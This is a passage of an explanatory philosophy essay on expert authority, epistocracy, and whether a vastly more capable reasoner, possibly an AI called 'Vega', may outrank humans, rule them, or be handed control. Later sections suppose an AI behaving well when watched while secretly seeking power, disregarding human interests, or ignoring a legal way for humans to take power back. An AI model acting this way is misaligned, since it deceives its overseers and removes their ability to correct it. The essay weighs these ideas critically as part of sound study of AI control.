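The calculation changes if voters' mistakes are not independent. If the expert's six opponents all copy their opinion from the same newspaper, they provide only one opinion, with a weight of 0.41 instead of 2.43, and the expert should win easily. If two opponents copied from each of three independent newspapers, the six would have a total weight of 1.22, still too little to outweigh her. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating people with related opinions as a bloc, finding the best way for the bloc to decide, and giving it a weight based on how often it is right.

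This also applies to experts, who can form a less accurate group than people who are individually worse judges. If three economists are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, a majority of them will be right 70% of the time. Three people who are each right only 65% of the time, but make independent mistakes, will have a correct majority about 72% of the time.

Agreement can even be a sign of error. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters. One is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and the other two are each usually right. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group should follow a two-to-one majority but do the opposite of a unanimous vote.

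A common defence of democracy also depends on voters making their mistakes independently. Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* compares a despot who is right 98% of the time with a crowd whose members are each right 52% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of the crowd will be right more often than the despot once the crowd has more than 2,633 members. But if each member is right only 48% of the time, a majority of a crowd that size will be right about 2% of the time.

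The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters do share mistakes about economics, such as underestimating the benefits of trading with foreigners. If most voters are biased in this way, they may be wrong about the steel tariff more often than right, and adding more voters will make the decision worse. But we can't use a theorem to find out whether economists share other mistakes, like paying too little attention to people who lose their jobs.

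### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts that a political decision can be good or bad and that some people are better judges of this than the rest of us, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. In a debate with Caplan on Cato Unbound, he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, we would have to decide whether Catholicism was true to know whether Catholics were entitled to impose their laws on everyone else. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide this. Estlund thinks replacing Catholics with economists would be no improvement.

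Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* says that there is sometimes a good answer to the question of why someone should be the boss, but that "because I know best" isn't one, even if it comes from the Pope or the writer's own mother.

Estlund thinks that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, but it can't be crazy or vicious. For example, a person can't reject a government's authority on the grounds that it gives too much power to fairies. But someone who isn't Catholic can reasonably deny that the Pope knows best, even if the Pope does, so the Pope's wisdom can't justify his authority over that person.

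Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is harder for Estlund to reject, because he accepts that education helps people to govern well. His demographic objection is that educated people might also have biases that outweigh this benefit. If they are more likely to be rich, white and male, or to belong to one religion, we could correct for that by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the population in those respects. But the sample might still contain an unusual number of racists, which would be hard to test, or have some harmful bias that nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks the history of governments that gave some citizens more power than others makes it reasonable to suspect such a bias, and his objection doesn't require him to show that one exists.

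Even if everyone agreed about who the better judges are, those judges might have biases that lead them to worse decisions. Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish this objection from the objection that people will reasonably disagree about who the better judges are.

Estlund's argument against giving extra votes to the educated also rules out giving extra votes to victims of injustice for their better understanding of injustice, since suffering might have distorted their judgment in other ways. He rejects only inequalities of power that rest on claims about who is wiser. He is willing to accept that legislators have more power than other citizens, and that a vote in Rhode Island counts for more than one in New York.

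Brennan replies that his exam doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. But these claims are hard to separate in an election. If four out of ten voters fail the exam, each of the other six has a sixth of the power instead of a tenth, and the four can ask what entitles the others to the extra power.

Brennan also points out that voting ages don't satisfy Estlund's requirement. A reasonable person could object that some 17-year-olds know more than some adults, or that adults might vote to leave large debts to their children. We put up with this injustice because it is fairly small, and Brennan thinks a good exam would be no worse. He thinks letting incompetent people vote is a much greater injustice, comparable to enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries.

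The comparison with voting ages is incomplete because almost everyone eventually turns 18, while people from disadvantaged groups might fail the exam more often. Brennan says that the injustice would lie in their disadvantage and not in the exam, just as it isn't unjust to require surgeons to have medical degrees even if some groups have had less chance to get them. But patients from those groups can still be treated by the surgeons who qualify, whereas citizens who lose the vote also lose one of their main ways of getting better schools.

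### Does Estlund's requirement defeat democracy too?

If it is reasonable to suspect educated voters of a hidden bias, it seems just as reasonable to suspect the whole electorate. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that an objection can't count against one voting system if it applies equally to every alternative. Votes have to be either equal or unequal, and both systems might suffer from biases nobody has noticed. He also points out that education might correlate with traits that improve judgment, such as less racial prejudice. Discovering such traits would strengthen the case for Mill's proposal to give educated voters extra votes.

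Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund wouldn't treat the Nazis' point of view as qualified, so their objections couldn't make it wrong for a small, better-informed minority to rule. Estlund may be willing to accept this. But then he isn't against epistocracy in every case, and he needs to explain which views are qualified.

Mulligan makes a similar argument in more detail. He holds that an objection to a form of government is unsound if it would rule out every plausible form of government. He thinks Estlund's objection fails this test because a reasonable person could use it against democracy. That person could accept that crowds are often wise but think that the biases Caplan describes outweigh their wisdom. They could also cite studies that found racism cost Barack Obama many votes in 2008, which is more evidence than Estlund offers against educated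 voters.

Estlund replies that unequal votes need extra justification because they place some people formally and permanently under the rule of others. A citizen who loses a vote on a steel tariff may win the next one, but someone with fewer votes always has less power. Mulligan objects that if all authority needs justification, the natural default is no government, not democracy. He also notes that people in a democracy have to obey officials they can barely control.

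Estlund seems to have a good answer to part of Mulligan's argument. One can defend equal votes without claiming that some people are wiser than others, so an objection to such claims doesn't count against equal votes. But Estlund also wants to defend democracy partly by the quality of its decisions, and Mulligan's argument is more damaging to that defense. If a mere suspicion of bias is enough to reject the claim that educated voters decide well, it should be enough to reject the same claim about everyone else.

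Mulligan sees three possible responses. We could conclude that no government is legitimate, stop requiring that a government's justification be acceptable to reasonable people, or define "reasonable objection" more strictly. He prefers the last, and would require an objection to be backed by at least some evidence of a bias. This would still allow objections to many voting exams, because people could point to the literacy tests that officials in the American South used to stop Black citizens from voting.

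Lippert-Rasmussen has his own reason to doubt that experts should rule, which applies even if everyone accepts their expertise. People may be more willing to carry out a decision they helped to make. Suppose experts design a vaccination plan that would save 100 lives if everyone followed it, but only half do, so it saves 50. Voters choose a plan that would save only 80, but 90% follow it, so it saves 72. The experts are right that their plan would save more lives if everyone followed it, but letting the voters choose saves more in practice. The argument doesn't apply if people would follow the experts' plan just as willingly.

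### When should we obey someone who knows better?

The philosopher Joseph Raz answers "What makes you boss?" differently. On his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate if people are better at doing what they already have reason to do when they follow its orders than when they rely on their own judgment. People owe it obedience because it provides this service, not as a reward for its knowledge.

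Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, describes an emergency on a plane. A passenger has a heart attack, and a doctor who can't perform the treatment herself tells you what to do. You already have a duty to try to save the passenger, and you will do it much better by following the doctor's instructions than by guessing. So you should do what she says because she says it, even if you can't see the point of every step.

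Because authority depends on this benefit, it can vary by person and by subject. A government's rules about medicines might bind most people but not a pharmacologist who knows more than the regulators, and the doctor on the plane has no authority over how you vote.

Raz adds that deciding some matters for ourselves is more important than deciding them correctly. Viehoff gives the example of romantic choices. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for you than you would, but that doesn't oblige you to marry him. This condition protects many of the choices that personal authority covers, and it fits Mill's view that a way of life can be best for someone because it is his own.

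The gambler is a harder case because he owes his family the rent, and he would be more likely to pay it if he obeyed a friend who told him to stop betting. If keeping a promise to his family matters more than choosing how to spend that money, Raz's thesis suggests that he should obey his friend. But she might still not be allowed to take his wallet, because a duty to obey someone is different from that person's right to use force. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, likewise denies that knowing what someone should do can alone justify coercing them.

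The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz confuses expertise with authority. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter defends Raz, arguing that expertise can justify political authority. But Peter adds that political decisions often concern complex questions on which nobody has reliable enough expertise, so citizens still need to be accountable to each other.

### Can citizens find the right expert?

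An expert's orders help us only if we can tell whose orders to follow. Suppose a woman judges political questions correctly 60% of the time. She could follow an expert who is right 90% of the time, but she might mistake a charlatan, who is right 30% of the time, for the expert. If she picks the expert half the time, she will be right 60% of the time, which is no better than trusting her own judgment. Viehoff concludes that expertise gives someone authority over us only if we can identify the expert more reliably than we can judge the question.

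We can often judge experts without sharing their expertise. People who can't make shoes can still tell whether their shoes fit, and patients can compare how often doctors cure a disease. But Viehoff thinks that making laws also requires moral expertise, because laws tell us what to do in light of all the relevant reasons. An economist may know how many jobs a tariff will save. To say whether the government should impose it, she also has to weigh those jobs against higher prices for everyone else.

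We have no independent way to check someone's record on moral questions. We can only ask whether their past judgments seem right to us after careful thought, so a socialist and a libertarian would choose different moral experts. Each might even be right to follow the expert they choose. But a government needs most people to obey the same laws, so neither expert would have authority over the whole country.

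We could look instead for signs of good judgment that everyone recognizes, such as a lack of bias. But many people are fairly unbiased, so this won't pick out a single ruler. Rarer virtues, such as an unusual sensitivity to injustice, might do so, but recognizing them takes moral judgment, so people would disagree again about who has them.

Viehoff expects things to go wrong over time if a country obeys experts without knowing that they are experts, the way young children obey their parents. Suppose its citizens traditionally obeyed their village elders, who happened to be wise. Power would attract people who wanted to become elders without becoming wise. Citizens who didn't know that wisdom was the reason to obey the elders wouldn't notice when the elders were no longer wise, and the elders would have little interest in telling them.

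It can be hard for the public to judge experts even on scientific questions. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, describes a disagreement over whether to give COVID-19 vaccines to children aged 12 to 15. A British committee advised against it because of uncertainty about safety, while the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it. Watson thinks people outside the field should suspend judgment when experts disagree about the facts. The British government then approved the vaccine despite the committee's advice, partly because it also considered mental health and missed school. That was a disagreement about what to take into account, which expertise in vaccines couldn't settle.

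One advantage of Viehoff's argument is that it doesn't assume people are equal or that authority must be acceptable to everyone. Even a society of slaveholders would have to accept it, if they claimed that slaves should obey them because they knew better. But as Viehoff recognizes, the argument depends on facts about real societies. If people agreed much more about morality, they might converge on the same expert.

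It also leaves Brennan a possible reply. Viehoff rejects the claim that we should obey experts in politics because they are experts, but he thinks expertise can be one reason to give someone an office that we already have other reasons to obey. Brennan could say that voting is a kind of office, and that a voting exam would help to fill it well. Viehoff would answer that equality may be part of what gives elected governments their authority, in which case an exam might improve the government's decisions but weaken our reason to obey them. He leaves the full defence of that answer for another time.

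### What may a better-informed person do?

Suppose Nora is an economist who correctly predicts that the steel tariff will leave the country poorer, though most voters support it. The views discussed here would allow her to do different things:

| View | What Nora may do about the tariff |
|---|---|
| Plato | Decide with the other rulers, if she is also wise enough to be one |
| Mill | Cast more votes than a less educated citizen |
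| Brennan | Vote while people who fail the exam may not |
| Estlund | Argue, cast her own vote and run for office, but not claim extra power because she knows best |
| Raz | Give orders to people who would act better by following them, except where they should decide for themselves |
| Viehoff | Hold an office that people obey for other reasons, and ask them to choose her for her expertise |

Viehoff would also let her give binding advice on a narrower question. For example, if citizens had already decided democratically to reduce carbon emissions as cheaply as possible, they might have a duty to follow her instructions on how to do it.

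Under all of these views, Nora may still try to change people's minds. Watson distinguishes the authority to say what others should believe from power over what they do. Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed, had that authority but not the power. If Nora has good evidence, voters who have seen it and still ignore her are making a mistake, but it doesn't follow that she may overrule them.

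Nora should also be clear about the limits of what she knows. Suppose the tariff would cost each household $200 a year and save 5,000 steelworkers' jobs. Nora may be the best judge of both figures, but voters could accept them and still think the jobs are worth the money. The gambler might have grown up in a steel town and know things she doesn't about what happens when a mill closes. On Estlund's view, that knowledge wouldn't entitle him to an extra vote either.

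## Would a far more capable reasoner be entitled to discount human interests and opinions?

Anna the engineer reasons much better than her dog. Suppose a being called Vega, which could be an enhanced human, an alien or an AI system, reasons better than Anna by at least as much. Vega might claim that it is entitled to give human interests less weight than its own, to ignore human opinions, or to make decisions for humans. Each claim needs its own argument. An infallible weather forecaster could safely ignore your opinion about tomorrow's rain, but her accuracy wouldn't make her toothache matter more than yours or entitle her to make decisions for you.

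### Is there a moral status above that of persons?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks Vega wouldn't matter more than Anna. He thinks persons have their status because they can reason about what to do and hold each other accountable. Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan treats this capacity as a threshold, so how well someone reasons makes no difference once they have reached it. If either Vega or Anna borrows the other's car without asking, the owner can demand a justification. Vega may give much better justifications than Anna, but they are still accountable to each other in the same way. Buchanan would call Vega an enhanced person, not a post-person (a being with a higher moral status than any person).

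Agar replies that the threshold might be weak, meaning that small differences above it don't matter but large ones do. A language school puts everyone with a moderate knowledge of Spanish in the intermediate class, though some know more than others, and puts someone who knows far more in the advanced class. Similarly, all human persons might have the same status because they are fairly close in reasoning ability, while Vega is far enough ahead to have a higher one. This would explain human equality as well as Buchanan's threshold does. But the school has an advanced class because advanced students need different lessons, and Agar still has to explain why better reasoning would call for different moral treatment.

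McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing capacities wouldn't raise a being's status, and suggests looking for new capacities instead. Capacities like self-consciousness seem to have emerged from combinations of simpler ones that animals have, so enhancing ours might also produce something new. For example, Vega might be able to experience other people's mental states from the inside while reflecting on them from its own point of view. McMahan thinks this would be better for moral agency than mere empathy.

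McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea that humans are already on the top level "too congenial to be true". That is a good reason to be less confident in it, though it doesn't show that a higher level exists. His example also doesn't establish that Vega would be on a higher level. If Vega could feel everyone's pain, it might treat people better, but we don't usually think that an empathetic person's own pain matters more than anyone else's.

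### Should we believe a being that says it matters more than us?

Agar thinks he can explain why we find a higher status so hard to describe. If it depends on a mental capacity, then anyone who fully understood that capacity would already have it. So we shouldn't expect to understand what makes post-persons special. He argues that they are nevertheless likely to be possible:

1. There is no upper limit on practical reasoning. Someone could in principle know everything about English, but there will always be more mathematics to discover, and practical reasoning is more like mathematics.
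2. We already know of three levels of moral status. Rocks have zero status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since there is unlimited room for improvement above us, there is probably a fourth level.
3. Beings far more intelligent than us would therefore probably conclude that they rank higher than we do.
4. If they were sincere, we should defer to them. Agar says it still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do.

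Agar compares the second step to the search for intelligent life on other planets, and thinks his argument is stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one. But three is still very few, and one of the cases is a rock. The other two seem to depend on different kinds of capacity, since sheep can feel, while persons can also reason. If the pattern continues, we should expect a fourth level for beings with some further kind of capacity, as McMahan suggests, but not for beings that only reason better.

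David Wasserman doubts that post-persons are likely to reach this conclusion in good faith, or that we would have good reason to accept it. He thinks Agar's faith in moral expertise is extreme even for a moral realist, someone who believes there are objective moral truths. Agar appeals to Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those that ideally rational and well-informed people would accept. Wasserman points out that Smith's only evidence is that people have gradually come to agree on issues such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. In these cases, people mostly learned not to rank some groups below others. If that is what moral progress looks like, more intelligent beings might also reject ranking post-persons above persons.

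The comparison with mathematics has another weakness. A student can follow a proof they could never have invented, such as the proof that 0.999… equals 1. If *x* = 0.999…, then 10*x* = 9.999…. Subtracting *x* from 10*x* gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. But on Agar's view, we couldn't follow Vega's reasons for ranking itself above us, so we would have to trust its conclusion without being able to check any of them.

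Vega also stands to gain from the answer. Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that it has a higher status than we do. Suppose also that it would claim a higher status 90% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it didn't, because even very intelligent beings may flatter themselves. Its claim should then raise our estimate only to about 27%. If it told us that we were its equals, our estimate should fall to about 6%. As with Aksel's father, we would learn more from Vega when it spoke against its own interest.

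### What could post-persons do to us?

A higher status might matter only in emergencies. McMahan supposes that we may kill an innocent person only if nothing else would stop others from wrongfully killing about a thousand innocent people. It might then be permissible to kill one person to save 900 post-persons, but wrong to kill a post-person to save fewer than 2,000 people. However, the post-persons in his example also live much longer than we do and have a greater capacity for well-being, so part of the difference may come from how much they would lose by dying.

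Agar fears that post-persons could also sacrifice us merely to gain something. We do painful experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, but we don't do them on people, even when the results would be useful. If people have this protection because they can reason, we would keep it after Vega arrived. If they have it because nothing else has a higher status, we would lose it. Agar thinks the second explanation is more likely, because beings with a higher status generally seem entitled to use those with a lower one. He concludes that we shouldn't risk creating post-persons, since we have no duty to create them and their needs would take priority over ours if they existed.

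The second explanation oddly implies that Anna could lose her protection because someone more important was born on another planet, even though nothing about her had changed. It is hard to see why that person's existence should make it permissible to experiment on her.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons might be possible, but not that creating them would be wrong. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The relevant comparison is therefore a world where humans treat monkeys only in morally justified ways. If morality required humans to compensate monkeys generously for any harm, the monkeys in that world might not be worse off at all.

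Douglas adds that benefits to post-persons might outweigh uncompensated harms to us. Adding people to a world that has animals but no people would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't clear that this would be wrong, because many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Ingmar Persson similarly argues in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) that Agar shows at most that creating post-persons would be bad for us, not that it would be bad overall. Anna could accept this and still object that she would be the one harmed.

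### Three routes to superhuman standing

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human.

Vega might count for more than we do if it had much more of something that already matters, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish. But we don't treat these differences as important among humans. Very emotional people don't deserve more consideration than calm ones, and better reasoners don't deserve more than worse ones. If everyone with enough of the relevant capacity has the same status, Vega would be our equal. To count for more, it would have to be so far ahead that it differed from us in kind, or have so much at stake that giving its interests equal weight would usually favour it.

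If Vega had 50 times as much future welfare to lose as Anna, there would be 50 times as much reason to save it, even if the two had equal status. But this would be because of Vega's welfare, and an agent might reason well without having any welfare. If Vega were a machine that felt nothing, then on Singer's view it would have no interests to weigh against Anna's toothache, however intelligent it was.

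Alternatively, Vega might have some valuable capacity that we can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't imagine following ethical rules. If moral status depends on only one thing, such as the ability to feel, no other capacity would raise Vega's. But if it depends on several things, we have no clear reason to think that humans have all of them. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that he can present this possibility only abstractly. Until someone can say more about the unknown capacity, nobody can use it to show that a particular being ranks above us.

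Finally, it may be hard to count some beings. AI persons might be able to copy themselves, merge or overlap. Suppose Vega splits into a hundred copies just before a doctor hands out painkillers and becomes one being again afterwards. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer to how many people it should count as. We might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. The extra weight could give Vega an advantage over Anna even if no copy mattered more than she does. That advantage wouldn't depend on how well Vega reasons, since a foolish being that could copy itself would have it too.

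### If humans rank above animals, does Vega rank above humans?

Many people think that humans matter more than dogs because humans reason better. Vega's advantage over humans in reasoning is at least as large as humans' advantage over dogs. So anyone who ranks humans above dogs for this reason seems committed to ranking Vega above humans.

Buchanan can reject this conclusion because he thinks humans can hold each other accountable and dogs can't, so Anna differs from her dog in kind but from Vega only in degree. Someone could object that a trained dog seems slightly accountable when it bites a guest. If that isn't enough to give the dog a person's status, Vega might think our own modest accountability isn't enough either. Buchanan could answer that Vega can give Anna a reason to consider and possibly reject, whereas Anna can only train her dog. This is a good answer as long as Anna can understand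 most of Vega's reasons, but if she couldn't, her position would be more like the dog's.

Other views of moral status have different implications:

| View | Why humans rank above dogs | Does Vega rank above humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration (Singer) | They don't, but they often have more at stake | No, but it may have more at stake |
| Scalar view (Kagan) | Their mental capacities are more developed | Yes, unless something prevents it |
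| Strong threshold (Buchanan) | They can hold each other accountable | No |
| Weak threshold (Agar) | They are far enough ahead | Probably |
| New capacities (McMahan) | They have capacities that dogs lack | Only if it has an important capacity that humans lack |
| Species membership | They are human | Not because it reasons better |

Kagan can treat the differences between ordinary adults as too small to matter, but not the difference between Anna and Vega. Basing status on species avoids this problem but raises another. McMahan points out that very different beings might belong to a new species with a higher status than ours, and that it would be odd if we needed a biologist to tell us how much they mattered.

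The argument is therefore most effective against people who justify eating pigs solely by our greater intelligence. They could accept that Vega may eat us, find a difference between pigs and people that doesn't also exist between people and Vega, or treat pigs better. Even if Vega ranked higher than us, it wouldn't follow that Vega could ignore our interests. On Kagan's view, a dog's pain matters, though less than a person's.

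### Which human opinions would still be worth hearing?

On many questions of fact, Vega could almost ignore our opinions. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions about engineering correctly 99% of the time, Anna answers them correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, Vega will be right about 96% of the time. Large groups of people could still be useful, though. If Vega were right 99.9% of the time, Shapley and Grofman's weights imply that 18 people who were each right 60% of the time could together outweigh it. But this also assumes that their mistakes are independent, and people who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes.

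Humans may know more than a far more capable reasoner about their own experiences. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI that understands neuroscience far better than we do but has no access to what it is like to be human. It would resemble the scientist in a thought experiment who knows everything about the physics of colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red, because she has spent her life in a black-and-white room. The AI might need us to tell it how things feel, though it isn't clear how much we could convey.

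Vega would also need to know what people want. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, better reasoning alone wouldn't let Vega infer our aims from our behaviour, so Vega would have a reason to ask the gambler what he hopes to get from an evening of roulette, and to take his answer seriously.

But asking for someone's opinion is different from letting them decide. If Vega treated our opinions only as evidence of what was good for us, all humans would be in the position of Schapiro's two-year-old, whose father could overrule her choice of pyjamas.

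Moral opinions are harder to assess. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) contrasts two traditions. Followers of Hume think that reason can tell us how to get what we want but not what to want. If they are right, Vega could reason perfectly and still want to fill the universe with paperclips, so its intelligence would be no evidence of good values. Followers of Kant think that some things are worth wanting and that rational beings will eventually come to want the same things. If they are right, Vega's values might be correct but not good for us. Even an AI designed to be friendly might discover that humans don't matter and reluctantly disregard our interests.

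We could check some of Vega's moral claims by asking for arguments we can follow. A person who would never have thought of an objection to slavery could still recognize a good one. If we couldn't follow the argument for a claim, we would have to rely on Vega's record, which would be as hard to check as the record of Viehoff's human moral experts.

Vega's motives might be even harder to check. It would behave well while we were watching whether it wanted to help us or was patiently seeking power. Its good behaviour would then have a likelihood ratio of about one, so we would learn almost nothing from it about Vega's motives. We would learn more from what Vega did when it thought it could get away with behaving badly, or from a reliable way of examining its inner workings.

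### Would better reasoning entitle Vega to rule?

Even if Vega knew what was good for us, it might have no right to decide for us. Conly supports coercive paternalistic laws, but she wants an elected government to make them. She rejects autocracy because weaknesses in reasoning are "a general human phenomenon", so they don't justify giving one group power over another. That reason wouldn't count against giving power to Vega, which doesn't share these weaknesses.

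One of her examples even seems to support Vega's rule. We accept that people need a doctor's permission to buy some medicines, because most people can't understand the relevant facts well enough, even after reading a lot about their symptoms. Compared with Vega, we might all be in this position on nearly every subject.

Conly could still object that Vega's rule would do more harm than good. To pass her tests for a coercive law, Vega would have to learn what people's goals were and how they ranked them. It would also have to take into account the distress of living under a ruler that nobody could remove. But if Vega did all this correctly and people were still better off, Conly would have few grounds for objecting, because she gives autonomy little weight.

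Someone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has a reason to reject her view of autonomy. On Mill's view, people who let Vega plan their lives would lose something important even if the plans were perfect. Estlund would still ask what gave Vega authority over them, though Raz's account might give it a great deal.

### Should we hand important decisions to AI?

Even if Vega had no right to take power, humans might be wise to give it some. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

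Bentham's Bulldog thinks that future AI systems could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and better able to keep up with rapid technological change, and that they should be willing to revise their values after careful reflection. Nearly every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, so we are probably making some too. For example, we may be wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and we might one day mistreat enormous numbers of digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog says David Duvenaud seems to support letting AI govern but fixing its values close to our current ones, and objects that this would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on everyone who came after them.

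The essay compares three kinds of future. In the best one, AI optimizes the world according to the right values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the best future's value, and that a future nobody deliberately guides by moral values would have less than 10% of the compromise's value. The unguided future would then have less than 1% of the best future's value.

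If these guesses are right, even an unreliable handoff could be worth trying. A handoff with a 5% chance of producing the best future, and otherwise producing nothing of value, would be worth 5 on average. But if there was also a 5% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the average would be zero, and keeping control would be better as long as the unguided future had any positive value. So the argument depends on how confidently we can rule out disasters.

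Bentham's Bulldog accepts that we shouldn't hand over power to an AI yet, and that we would first need strong evidence that it wasn't secretly pursuing other goals. The AI should also have stable preferences, be open to changing its mind for good reasons, and have succeeded at less important tasks, such as running a company. We could test its philosophical ability by asking professional philosophers to compare it with the best humans.

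That last test might not be enough. Philosophers can recognize a clever argument, but they disagree about which moral conclusions are true, so an AI could impress them by being persuasive. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that most people would reject some of the best advice. But they would probably reject terrible advice too, so we couldn't use their resistance to distinguish the two.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against letting AI advise us while we keep the final decision, on the grounds that giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his play. This is true if Carlsen is trying to win. If he might have taken a bribe to lose, a veto could be useful even to a much weaker player. We can also see who won a chess game, whereas people disagree about what would count as a good future.

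Another safeguard would be to act only when AI systems from several companies agreed. But systems trained on similar data might all make the same mistake. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that an early handoff should include a legal way for humans to take power back. This would make a handoff more like democracy, in which voters can remove their representatives. But it would protect us only if the AI obeyed the law.

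Some people will object that a handoff would take away humans' political voice. Bentham's Bulldog replies that digital minds could greatly outnumber humans, so refusing them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings, and that if they could vote, they would gradually come to make most decisions. This argument supports equal rights rather than rule by better reasoners, and it would apply even if the digital minds reasoned as badly as the gambler. Giving them votes also makes Schwitzgebel's counting problem urgent, because anyone who could copy a voter a million times could win an election.

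The essay describes a compromise in which humans would remain in control of the solar system while AI made decisions about the rest of the universe. People could then keep most of their authority over their own lives, as long as the AI honored the agreement.

### Could a well-meaning superintelligence follow our wishes?

Even an AI that sincerely wanted to follow our wishes might not be able to, because it might have options that we couldn't understand. Conitzer illustrates this by imagining that ants had somehow managed to make humans serve them. He tells several stories about what might happen:

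- Humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony. They start breeding anteaters so that they can kill more of them, and some of the ants get eaten.
- Humans may only give the ants advice. They can tell them where to find food, but they can't explain infectious disease, so a fungus kills many of the ants.
- Humans may only do things that the ants can recognize. They can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.
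- A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop more quickly.

Strict limits on what the humans may do also stop them from helping. The council has more freedom, but the ants' opinions have little influence on its decisions. Conitzer isn't sure the council's question makes sense, because ants that could understand relativity would be very different from ants. If the council simply maximized the ants' pleasure, it would mostly be following its own view of what was good for them.

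An AI that tried to work out what humans would want after ideal reflection could have the same problem. Conitzer thinks we might feel more comfortable leaving the future to it if there were moral truths for it to discover. But he asks whether, even then, we would accept the answer if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and be replaced by a society of lizards.

Our situation might be better than the ants', because we can ask questions and understand at least some of the answers. But Conitzer doubts that people could understand everything important that an AI discovered, even with help, partly because quantum physics already seems to be near the limit of what we can grasp.

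But we don't always have to understand how something works to decide whether we want it. Patients choose between treatments without knowing much chemistry, because a doctor can tell them how each one would affect their lives. Vega might often be able to do the same for us. It could tell the gambler how much an evening of roulette would cost him on average, and then ask whether he still wanted to play.
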